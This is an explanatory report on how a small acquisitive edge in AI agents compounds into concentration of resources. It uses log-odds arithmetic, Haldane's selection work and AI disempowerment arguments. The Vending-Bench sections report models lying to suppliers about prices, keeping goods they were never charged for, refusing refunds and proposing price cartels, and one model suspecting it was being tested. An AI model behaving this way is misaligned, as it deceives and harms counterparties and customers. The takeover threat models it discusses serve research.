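# How long a small acquisitive edge takes to concentrate resources: edge size, cycle speed and horizon

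## The question and the quantities it turns on

Resources tend to concentrate when one party grows faster than the rest and reinvests its gains. The difference in growth can be small, because a small difference repeated many times has the same effect as a large one repeated a few times. Economists study this process in fortunes and firms, and biologists in competing strains of an organism. More recently, writers on AI safety have considered it in AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps and may spend money or computing power along the way.

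Suppose a group of AI agents holds 1% of all the resources in a market, and its holdings grow by 1% more than everyone else's in each round of trading and reinvestment. When $100 in other hands becomes $102, $100 in the group's hands becomes $103.02. The group holds half of everything after about 462 rounds, which takes 462 years at one round a year or 15 months at one round a day.

The 15-month figure depends on the group getting the full 1% advantage every day instead of once a year. This is a strong assumption, because a daily 1% compounds over a year to a 38-fold gain on everyone else. A shopkeeper who earns 1% a year more than the shop across the road will not earn 1% a day more by doing the accounts every evening. Whether fast agents resemble that shopkeeper or find a new advantage in each round is an empirical question.

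### Compounding and logarithms

Compounding means that earlier gains also grow. A holding that grows by 1% a round is 1.01 times its starting value after one round and 1.0201 times after two. After a hundred rounds it is about 2.7 times its starting value, compared with 2 times if each round added only 1% of the original amount. It doubles roughly every 70 rounds.

Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of a number, written ln, is the power to which one must raise the constant 2.718 to get that number. So ln 1 is 0, ln 2 is about 0.693 and ln 1.01 is about 0.00995. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, which means that a hundred rounds of 1% growth come to 100 × 0.00995, or 0.995, and 2.718 raised to the power 0.995 gives back the 2.7. For small percentages the logarithm nearly equals the percentage itself. (The constant 2.718 usually goes by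 the letter e. From here on, e stands for something else, the edge.)

The ratio of the group's holdings to everyone else's can compound indefinitely, while the group's share of the total can't exceed 100%. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.01 each round, however the size of the market changes. Its natural logarithm therefore rises by 0.00995 per round, from −4.595 at the start to 0 when the two sides hold equal amounts. That takes 4.595 / 0.00995, or about 462 rounds.

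Biologists measure a competitive advantage in the same way. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* describes an experiment in which two strains of a bacterium that lives inside insect cells competed in a culture of fly cells. The researchers plotted the logarithm of the ratio between the strains against time and estimated one strain's advantage from the slope. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) explains that, in general, a constant advantage makes the ratio grow exponentially, while the share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears 100%.

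### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share (S) | The fraction of all resources in the system that an agent, or a group of like agents, holds | $1 million in a $100 million market is a share of 0.01 |
| Odds | S divided by (1 − S) | A share of 1% gives odds of 1/99; a share of half gives odds of 1 |
| Log-odds | The natural logarithm of the odds | −4.595 at 1%, 0 at half, +4.595 at 99% |
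| Edge (e) | The difference in logarithmic growth per cycle between the favoured agent or group and everyone else | Growth of 3% against 2% gives ln 1.03 − ln 1.02, about 0.0098 |
| Cycle | One complete round in which an agent commits resources, gets them back with a gain or loss, and can commit them again | A farmer sows, harvests, sells and can buy seed again |
| Cycle time | The calendar time one cycle takes, including every wait | An order takes a second, but the money comes free two days later: two days |
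| Turnover | The fraction of an agent's resources exposed to the advantage in one cycle | A fund that puts a tenth of its capital into the favourable trade has a turnover of 0.1 |
| Retention | The fraction of gains that an agent keeps and reinvests | An agent that hands its owner 80 cents of every dollar gained retains 0.2 |
| Horizon | The calendar time for which the edge and the rules of the system last | Rivals copy a pricing method after six months: six months |
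| Concentration | A stated large share, by default half of all resources, in the hands of one agent or group | The group in the opening example gets there at cycle 462 |

In writing on AI, "horizon" also commonly means how far ahead an agent plans or the length of task a model can complete, but this report uses it in neither sense.

The edge is the easiest of these quantities to get wrong. "Grows 1% faster" can mean that the group's holdings gain an extra 1% each cycle, as in the opening example, or that its growth rate is 1% higher than the others' rate, so that it grows by 5.05% when they grow by 5%. In the second case the edge is only about 0.0005, and the group needs some 9,650 cycles to reach half. Chevin found that this confusion was widespread in experimental evolution, where many studies reported the ratio of two growth rates. How fast one strain displaces another depends on the difference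 between the rates, which can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

Chevin also objected to the units. An advantage per hour in bacteria is comparable with an advantage per day in worms only after each is multiplied by the organism's generation time. Similarly, the size of an edge per cycle determines how many cycles it takes to concentrate resources, but converting that number into calendar time requires the length of a cycle.

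### A disposition, an advantage and a large share

An acquisitive bias is a slight disposition to obtain, keep or reinvest more resources than the task requires or than comparable agents would. An agent that books two servers for a job that needs one shows this bias. Observers can look for it directly in behaviour. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, has a category for actions aimed mainly at control, influence or surplus resources beyond what short-term survival requires. It has a separate category, self-preservation, for actions such as attacking a neighbour for the food an agent needs to stay alive.

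A bias toward acquiring resources may give an agent no edge in growth, and the edge can easily be negative, so that the agent grows more slowly than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a small formal result showing that if an agent receives extra options for free, and nothing else changes, the best outcome it could expect to reach cannot get worse. Real acquisition seldom meets those conditions. A second server costs rent, acquisition takes time and may provoke other parties to respond, and a trained system may use what it gathers poorly.

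An edge can also arise without any acquisitive bias. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They all ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before any task. In one version of the market, each agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (a word or fragment of a word) it produced. Agents whose balance fell below zero dropped out, and altered copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts took their places. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory, so none could have been trying to get rich. Terse prompts still spread. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and by the last round the descendants of a single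 founding agent made up 93% of the population on average.

A large share also doesn't prove that its holder had an edge. Pilgrim and colleagues ran another version with no payments, in which two agents dropped out at random each round. The most successful lineage still grew from one agent in twenty (5%) to 32% on average. Some lineage had to come out ahead, so a winner picked out afterwards can seem to have had an edge when it was only lucky.

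Philosophers who write about power-seeking AI have found similar gaps in the argument. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. He treats it as a further premise that a capable agent would gain power and, by doing so, leave humanity with none. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He grants that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, as a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be. But agents have several goals, and most would not do whatever it takes to achieve one of them. Money would be useful to Thorstad, for example, but he would not rob a bank to get it. He argues that a case for catastrophe must show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he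 finds that the leading arguments fail to show this.

That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks an AI system will *want* to take over. It is weaker against an argument from compounding, in which no agent needs to want a large share and each one just keeps a little more than it should. But anyone making the compounding argument has to show that this mild bias produces a real edge, and that the edge lasts for hundreds of cycles.

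### One holder or many alike

In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, no agent ever filled more than one of the twenty places, so the 93% belonged to a lineage. The arithmetic is the same for a lineage as for a single agent. A group with a 1% share and a constant edge of 1% reaches half of the total after 462 cycles, whether it consists of one agent or of ten thousand that each end up with 0.005%.

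The result means something different depending on whether one agent or many hold the resources. A single holder of half the market can decide what to do with it, while ten thousand similar agents may compete with each other, and many of them may go broke even as the group's share grows. Their combined share still matters if they all tend to make the same choices, because it leaves less for everyone outside the group.

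AI holders are harder to count than human ones. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and swarm, and that what looks like one agent is often a group of instances running on several models. A claim that "an AI" might come to hold half of something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which instances count as one holder.

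### Why the question comes up for AI agents

AI agents differ from earlier fortune-builders in that people can copy them cheaply, they can run around the clock, and they can transact without a person approving each step. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that a neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor ticks about two billion times. Machines also need not tire, and they are far easier to copy than brains. A processor's tick is different from a cycle in the sense used here, since a faster chip does not make a borrower repay sooner. Carlsmith also argued that power-seeking by AI systems might scale "in aggregate" to the disempowerment of humanity, which allows for the combined effect of many agents. However, that argument starts from systems whose unintended power-seeking does, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage,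 rather than from mildly acquisitive agents.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the worry about mild tendencies. It argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. Firms that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete firms that don't, money stops flowing mainly to human workers, and this loss of influence can continue even while every system does what its local instructions require. The paper proposes tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, which is a group share in the sense above. The advantage it describes comes mostly from AI being cheaper and easier to scale than people. An acquisitive bias could add to that advantage, but the paper's argument doesn't require one.

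*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) comes closest to a formal model in which the bias itself drives the concentration of resources. In the model, machines divide their output between goods for people and more machines, and a small software error can tilt the division towards machines. If buyers can see exactly how each machine is programmed, the price of tilted machines falls and they die out. If transparency is less than perfect, slightly tilted machines spread, because as the tilt gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the reproductive advantage. The only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and human consumption is zero. The paper shows which equilibria survive a small disturbance, but not how long it takes to reach them.

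In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect agents to trade with one another "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". They cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and suggest that such gaps could matter more among agents than among people simply because agents may interact much more often. Their argument matches the opening example of a small edge repeated over many cycles, and it assumes that the edge recurs with each interaction.

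Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could happen. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour selfish AI systems. He added that anyone who expects this pressure to be weak must believe that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few distinct agents, and that they will not compete much. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich did not find the case compelling as it stands. Boudry later accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought other researchers had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that AI systems can already copy themselves without explicit prompting, and that nobody should speak about the timescale with much confidence.

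## How many cycles a constant edge needs

The reasoning in the opening example works for any edge, starting share and target, as long as the edge is the same size in every cycle and luck plays no part.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a group holds an amount A and everyone else together holds B. In one cycle, the group's holdings grow by a factor of 1 + a and everyone else's by a factor of 1 + b. If the group's holdings grow by 3%, for example, a is 0.03.

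The group's odds are A / B. One cycle later the odds are A(1 + a) / B(1 + b), which is the old figure multiplied by (1 + a) / (1 + b). The next cycle multiplies them by the same number again, and so on. After n cycles:

odds = starting odds × ((1 + a) / (1 + b))ⁿ

In logarithms, this becomes:

log-odds = starting log-odds + n × e, where e = ln(1 + a) − ln(1 + b)

Here e is the edge. Solving for n gives the number of cycles:

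**n = (final log-odds − starting log-odds) / e**

If the group grows by 3% a cycle and everyone else by 2%, e is 0.02956 − 0.01980, or 0.00976. Going from 1% to half then takes 4.595 / 0.00976, or about 471 cycles. That is nine more than in the opening example, because 1.03 / 1.02 is slightly less than 1.01.

As in the opening example, the size of the whole market doesn't affect how fast shares change. Felsenstein (2019) illustrates this in *Theoretical Evolutionary Genetics* with two pairs of competing strains. In the first pair, each individual leaves 1.01 offspring in one strain and 1 in the other. In the second pair, they leave 101 and 100. The second population grows very quickly and the first hardly at all, but the mix of strains changes at the same pace in both. Similarly, a boom that doubles everyone's holdings leaves their shares unchanged, as does a 2% tax on all holdings.

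A loss that isn't proportional can change the edge. Suppose two strains leave six and five offspring per parent, a 20% advantage, and crowding then reduces each parent's offspring by two. They now leave four and three, and the advantage is 33%. Felsenstein warns that a fixed loss like this takes a larger share from the strain that was already behind.

### What the formula gives for different edges

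In the table below, an edge of 1% multiplies the odds by 1.01 each cycle, so e is 0.00995. The other edges follow the same rule.

| Edge per cycle | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 90% | From one in a million to 50% | From one in a million to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 45,954 | 67,927 | 138,162 | 160,135 |
| 0.1% | 4,597 | 6,796 | 13,822 | 16,021 |
| 1% | 462 | 683 | 1,388 | 1,609 |
| 5% | 94 | 139 | 283 | 328 |

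Halving the edge doubles the number of cycles. For a group that starts with 1% of resources, the number of cycles needed to reach half is about 460 divided by the edge in per cent. For an edge of 5%, this gives 92 cycles, and the true figure is 94. The approximation is closer for smaller edges.

A very small edge is certain to work only if the population is infinitely large and the advantage never varies. Felsenstein explains that, for genes under these conditions, an advantage 1,000 times smaller produces the same changes but takes about 1,000 times as long. In a real population, chance can outweigh a very small edge.

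The starting share matters much less than the edge. A group that starts with a share of one in a million needs only three times as many cycles to reach half as a group that starts with 1%, even though its share is ten thousand times smaller. While a share is small, each tenfold increase takes about the same number of cycles, roughly 231 at an edge of 1%. Getting from one in a million to 1% takes four tenfold increases, or about 927 cycles, and getting from 1% to half takes another 462.

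So a small starting share delays concentration much less than a small edge does. Cutting the edge from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the wait by ten. Delaying a group with a 1% edge for equally long would require a starting share of about one part in a hundred billion billion, which for any real resource means starting with nothing.

The number of cycles also depends moderately on what share counts as "concentration". At an edge of 1%, the group takes another 221 cycles to go from half to 90% of the total, and 241 more to go from 90% to 99%. It never reaches 100%, because the others' share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

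### The path from a small share to a large one

The log-odds rise by the same amount in every cycle, but the share rises by different amounts. For a group with a 1% edge, the next table divides the time it takes to reach a half share into ten equal parts.

| Part of the wait completed | Cycle | Share, starting from 1% | Cycle | Share, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 0.0001% |
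| One tenth | 46 | 1.6% | 139 | 0.0004% |
| Two tenths | 92 | 2.5% | 278 | 0.0016% |
| Three tenths | 139 | 3.9% | 417 | 0.006% |
| Four tenths | 185 | 6.0% | 555 | 0.025% |
| Five tenths | 231 | 9.1% | 694 | 0.1% |
| Six tenths | 277 | 13.7% | 833 | 0.4% |
| Seven tenths | 323 | 20.1% | 972 | 1.6% |
| Eight tenths | 369 | 28.5% | 1,111 | 5.9% |
| Nine tenths | 416 | 38.7% | 1,250 | 20.1% |
| All | 462 | 50% | 1,388 | 50% |

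Halfway through the cycles it needs to reach a 50% share, the group that started at 1% still holds less than a tenth of the total. The group that started at one in a million holds a thousandth at its own halfway point, and it spends two thirds of its cycles below 1%.

A group with share S and edge e gains roughly e × S × (1 − S) in share per cycle. With an edge of 1%, a group with a 1% share gains about 0.01 percentage points per cycle. At a share of half, the same edge adds about 0.25 points, some 25 times as much. Past half, the gains shrink because less is left to take from everyone else, and the second half of the S-shaped curve mirrors the first.

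This makes the share a poor early warning. Someone who watches the first group go from 1% to 1.6% in 46 cycles and extends that trend in a straight line will predict that it needs about 3,900 cycles to reach half, but it actually needs 462. Someone who plots the log-odds instead, as in the experiment with fly cells, can estimate the edge from the slope early on, though in practice with some noise.

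### When gains are not reinvested

All of this assumes that the group reinvests its gains. If it doesn't, its holdings grow in a straight line and the numbers are very different.

Suppose a group has $1 million in a $100 million market, the other $99 million stays constant, and the group earns 1% a cycle on whatever it has invested. If it reinvests everything, it matches the other $99 million after 462 cycles and holds half the total. If it instead moves each gain into an account that pays nothing, it earns $10,000 every cycle and takes 9,800 cycles to gain the $98 million it needs to match the rest. After 462 cycles, it has $5.62 million, or 5.4% of the total.

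The starting share also matters far more when a group doesn't reinvest. A group that begins with $100 in the same market, one part in a million, earns a dollar a cycle and needs about 100 million cycles to reach half. Starting ten thousand times smaller makes its wait about ten thousand times longer, but would only triple the wait for a group that reinvests.

A group that doesn't reinvest can lose share to others that do, even if it earns a better return. Suppose the $1 million group earns 3% a cycle and sets aside the $30,000 each time, while the others earn 2% and reinvest it. The group's share rises to a peak of about 1.08% around cycle 17, then falls back to 1% by cycle 40 and to 0.13% by cycle 200.

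### Haldane's count of generations

Biologists worked out this arithmetic a century ago to answer a similar question. Darwin's theory required that small advantages could transform a species, and some critics doubted there had been enough time. In *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, the British geneticist Haldane (1924) argued that a satisfactory theory had to be quantitative and show that selection could change a species fast enough to explain the changes that had taken place. Others had already calculated particular cases, but *Natural selection and gene substitution*, a later paper on the same equations, credits him with the first extensive use of the method.

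Haldane began with the simplest case, in which two types compete without interbreeding. This case covers asexual organisms and separate species that live off the same resources. Competition between such species is the closest biological parallel to competition between groups of investors or agents. Haldane let 999 of one type survive for every 1,000 of the other and found that the favoured type needs 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. The formula above gives 9,186.

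Haldane (1959) said in his lecture *The Theory of Natural Selection To-day* that an advantage of one in a thousand would be much more than enough to explain a change such as the lengthening of horses' teeth, which averaged about 4% per million years. He added that detecting such an advantage would take a sample of several million animals, while a few hundred would be enough to detect an advantage of 10%. An edge can therefore transform a population even when it is far too small to notice by comparing individuals.

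Most animals do interbreed, and for them Haldane got very different numbers. An animal inherits two copies of each gene, one from each parent. A version of a gene is dominant if a single copy is enough to produce its trait, and recessive if the trait appears only in animals with two copies. His 1924 paper gives the generations needed in each case, again for an advantage of one in a thousand:

| Proportion with the favoured trait | Types do not interbreed | Favoured version is dominant | Favoured version is recessive |
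|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 1% | 6,921 | 6,920 | 309,780 |
| 1% to 50% | 4,592 | 4,819 | 11,664 |
| 50% to 99% | 4,592 | 11,664 | 4,819 |
| 99% to 99.999% | 6,921 | 309,780 | 6,920 |

While a favoured dominant version is rare, it spreads almost as fast as in the simple formula, because nearly every copy is in an animal that shows the trait and so gets the full advantage. It slows down at the end, when the old recessive version has become rare. The remaining recessive copies are mostly in animals that also carry one dominant copy, and these animals do as well as any others.

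When 1% of the animals still show the old trait, the old version makes up 10% of all copies of the gene, because the chance of inheriting two is 0.1 × 0.1. Only a tenth of those copies are in animals that suffer the disadvantage. By the time 0.001% show the trait, that fraction is about one in 300. Selection therefore removes the old version more and more slowly, even though the difference in survival between animals with and without the trait hasn't changed. A favoured recessive version spreads slowly at the beginning for the same reason, so its first step takes 309,780 generations.

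In Felsenstein's comparison, a recessive version that kills every animal with two copies takes 999,998 generations to fall from half of all copies to one in a million. A version that lowers its carrier's fitness by just 1% for each copy takes 1,375. The 1% disadvantage works much faster because it always applies, while the fatal one seldom does.

Money has no equivalent of genetic dominance, so the column for types that don't interbreed is the one that applies to shares of resources. Idle capital is probably the closest financial counterpart to a hidden gene copy. A fund may have an excellent trading method, but its overall edge will be small if it only ever uses that method on one dollar in 300.

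### The peppered moth

Haldane also used the calculation in reverse, to estimate an advantage from an observed change. The peppered moth is normally pale. A dark form, produced by a dominant gene, appeared in Manchester in 1848 and had completely replaced the pale form there by about 1900. He assumed that at most 1% of the moths were dark in 1848 and at least 99% in 1898. At one generation a year, the change happened within 50 generations.

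His method gave a minimum selection coefficient of 0.332, which is an advantage of about 50% for the dark form, since only about two pale moths survived to breed for every three dark ones. An addition error made the coefficient very slightly too high, but this does not affect the conclusion. He checked the result by working through the generations one at a time and found that a coefficient of 0.3 would produce the change in 48 generations. Dark moths would have been in the majority after only 13. The other 35 were needed to remove the remaining pale moths, as expected with a dominant gene.

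Later work supports strong selection but a smaller advantage. Cook and Turner (2020), in *Fifty per cent and all that*, consider 15–30% more plausible than 50%. They also give a formula, the same odds rule that opens this section, which uses only the proportions of dark and pale moths and ignores the hidden copies. With Haldane's assumed proportions, it gives an advantage of about 20%.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the final proportion of 99%, which was an assumption. Some later accounts of the same history put it at 95%, and with that one change the table in the 1924 paper gives an advantage of about 25% instead of 50%. Cook and Turner point out that above 90%, a small increase in the proportion of dark moths requires a large increase in their advantage. The simple odds rule is less sensitive, but the same change still lowers its estimate from 20% to 16%. Estimates of an edge from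 a starting and a final share are therefore less reliable when either share is close to zero or 100%, because a small counting error there changes the log-odds a lot.

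## How an acquisitive bias becomes an edge

An edge determines how many cycles concentration takes, but an acquisitive agent doesn't come with an edge attached. It has habits, such as pushing for a better price or hanging on to money it should return. These habits affect its growth only through the deals it makes, how much it puts into them and what it keeps afterwards. For small numbers, a rough rule is:

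**edge ≈ advantage per transaction × turnover × retention − extra cost of acquiring**

The advantage per transaction is how much more the agent gains than its rivals on each dollar it commits. The extra cost is the fraction of its holdings it spends each cycle to get that advantage.

Suppose an agent gains 2% more than its rivals on each deal, commits a quarter of its holdings per cycle and retains 60% of the gain. Its holdings grow faster than its rivals' by 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.3% per cycle. If the extra bargaining uses computing time worth 0.1% of its holdings each cycle, the edge is 0.2%, and the agent takes about 2,300 cycles to go from 1% to half of total resources. Using 2% as the edge would give an estimate of about 230 cycles.

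This rule assumes that the agent and its rivals have the same turnover and retention. If a bias changes those too, one has to calculate each side's growth separately and subtract. Suppose everyone earns 5% on the money they commit, commits half of what they have and retains 40% of the profit, so that they all grow by 1% per cycle. An agent that raises any one of these figures by a tenth (to 5.5%, 55% or 44%) grows by 1.1% and needs about 4,600 cycles to go from a 1% share to half. An agent that raises all three by a tenth grows by 1.33% and needs about 1,400.

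### What a bias can change

All four terms of the formula appear in *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which an AI model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The test comes from Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location, and bargains with wholesalers by email. Some suppliers overcharge, some go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The model is instructed that only its final bank balance counts, so the test measures how well models acquire money when told to and can't show whether they would do it unasked.

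A bias can raise the advantage per transaction through harder bargaining, whether honest or dishonest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and got the soda for $1.00.

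Harder bargaining can also drive customers away. A seller that raises its margin from 5% to 6% but loses a fifth of its sales earns less than before, because 6 × 0.8 is 4.8. A bias that raises one factor in the formula may lower another.

An agent raises its turnover by leaving less money idle, ordering more stock or running many jobs at once. By contrast, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most advanced models of 2026, placed only small orders and so never got wholesale prices. It also haggled weakly, and it came 12th. Throughout the year, it correctly suspected that it was in a test.

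Retention falls when an agent pays its owner, gives a refund or spends money on something that earns nothing. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' requests for refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Retention can matter even without skill at trading, as when some households save more of their income than others. Low retention can also cancel out a great deal of skill. An agent that returns all its gains to its owner has zero retention, however well it bargains, unless the owner puts the money back under its control.

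Acquiring can also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra, the leading model in the September results, finished the year with $15,515 on average, $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol. But running Astra for a simulated year cost $810 in fees, compared with $104 for Sol, which reduces Astra's lead to $381.

### Gains at other people's expense

A lower price for soda moves money from the supplier to the agent without creating new wealth. Under one simple assumption, gains of this kind follow the same law as gains through faster growth, even though the group will eventually run short of people to take from.

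Let k be the fraction of its holdings that a member of the favoured group would gain per cycle if it dealt only with outsiders. (This is the advantage per transaction times turnover, with everything retained and no extra cost.) Now assume that partners meet in proportion to wealth. If the group has a share S, its members do a fraction S of their business with each other, where one member's gain is another's loss. They do the remaining 1 − S with outsiders, so the group's holdings grow by k(1 − S). Outsiders do a fraction S of their business with the group, so their holdings shrink by kS. The difference between the two rates is

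k(1 − S) + kS = k

which doesn't depend on S. The books also balance. The group's total gain is S × k(1 − S), and the outsiders' total loss is (1 − S) × kS, which is the same amount.

With k at 1%, the rates are:

| Group's share | Group gains per cycle | Everyone else loses per cycle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
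| 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1% |

The group goes from 1% to half of everything in about 461 cycles, one fewer than in the opening example. While the group is small, everyone else barely notices its gains, because they lose only a cent per $100 each cycle. By the time the group has half, they are losing 50 cents per $100 each cycle.

If the group's members deal only with outsiders, their own growth stays at k while the outsiders' losses grow, so the edge becomes k / (1 − S). The edge has doubled by the time the group's share, S, reaches one half. If the members deal mostly with each other, the edge shrinks towards zero.

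### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of the advantage one AI agent gains over another per transaction. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their used belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices, and the answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking with anyone. The participants then met to exchange the goods.

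Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one all-Opus market was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

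Random assignment makes the comparison useful because the same person, with the same goods and instructions, could have a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price across all four markets was $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, so the stronger model seems to have raised turnover as well as the gain per deal.

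Prices were highest when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, averaging $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. These averages cover different items, but they fit the transfer calculation's assumption that the advantage disappears when members of the favoured group meet.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. An edge may last longer if the people it disadvantages can't see it, since they have no obvious reason to switch agents.

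The seller's advantage of $2.68 on a price of $20.05 is about 13%. If the agent sells a tenth of its holdings in each cycle and keeps all the gains, its edge is about 1.3% per cycle. At that rate, a group's share grows from 1% to half in roughly 345 cycles, or between six and seven years if a cycle takes a week.

The experiment can't support that number, partly because the turnover is an assumption. With a turnover of 1%, the answer is about 3,440 cycles, and with everything on sale in every cycle it is 37. The price advantage is also uncertain. Anthropic reports a p-value of 0.030, which means that if the models were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. That p-value implies a 95% range for the advantage of roughly $0.26 to $5.10, which gives anything from about 3,500 cycles to about 180, even with turnover fixed at a tenth. Anthropic adds that the agents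 chose their own deals. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimate may overstate how much better it was at bargaining.

The bigger problem is that gains in Project Deal didn't compound. It lasted one week, and nobody put the proceeds into a second round, so coming out $30 ahead didn't give anyone more to sell. Used goods also leave unusual room for haggling, because they have no standard price. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 in one market and $35 in another, a gap that would be hard to find in wheat or government bonds. The traders were volunteers selling to colleagues at a single company, in a market that Anthropic didn't try to make competitive.

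### Wanting more and getting more

An acquisitive bias is a disposition, and Project Deal also has evidence on dispositions. One participant wanted an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another was anxious to seem nice to colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

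Aggression made no significant difference to whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for those asking prices, the gap fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but that difference wasn't significant either. The agents were following their instructions. For example, one participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent stayed in character throughout.

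Wanting more is therefore not the same as having an edge. By the central estimates, a better model helped sellers nearly three times as much as an aggressive instruction did. The instruction seems not to have helped buyers at all.

This doesn't prove that aggressive bargaining has no benefit. Participants chose their own bargaining style, so the comparison wasn't random. As with Haldane's animals, an effect can also be too small to detect in a sample of 69 but large enough to compound. The sellers' remaining gap of 95 cents is 4.7% of the mean price. At a turnover of a tenth, that would give an edge of 0.47%, enough to take a group from 1% to half in about 970 cycles. Anthropic also notes some tension between its result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform. Finally, an instruction to haggle differs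 from a trained disposition, which could also affect which deals an agent looks for and what it does with the proceeds.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, treat disposition as one part of an agent's quality, alongside intelligence, speed, reliability and tool use. They argue that an aggressive disposition can help in a negotiation but do harm in customer service, where politeness matters. They expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, though they think disposition may become more important as agents deal with each other more often. If they are right, the same bias could give an agent an edge in one line of business and a disadvantage in another.

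### Running a business

Vending-Bench gives every model the same instruction to maximise its balance, so differences in the results mostly reflect ability and what each model is willing to do. Andon Labs also records how the models behave in solo runs and in an "arena" where several models run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance, solo | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
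| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The most honest of the five models earned the most, which shows that a model can acquire a lot without cheating. It doesn't show that honesty raises earnings, because the models differ in many other ways. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, but not because it gave up cartels, since these balances come from solo runs, in which there was nobody to collude with. Andon Labs says that the best models keep working at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices, either by negotiating persistently or by looking for better suppliers.

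Astra multiplied its starting money by 31 and Opus 5.5 by about 18, so Astra finished with 1.68 times as much. If that ratio compounded every year, Astra would have about 180 times as much after ten years. But one vending machine can sell only so many drinks, whether its operator has $500 in the bank or $15,000. If each model earned the same profit every year, Astra would have only about 1.7 times as much after ten years. In the formula, turnover falls as the balance grows, because the machine can't use the extra money. An advantage in running one machine becomes a lasting edge only if the agent can buy more machines and run them equally well.

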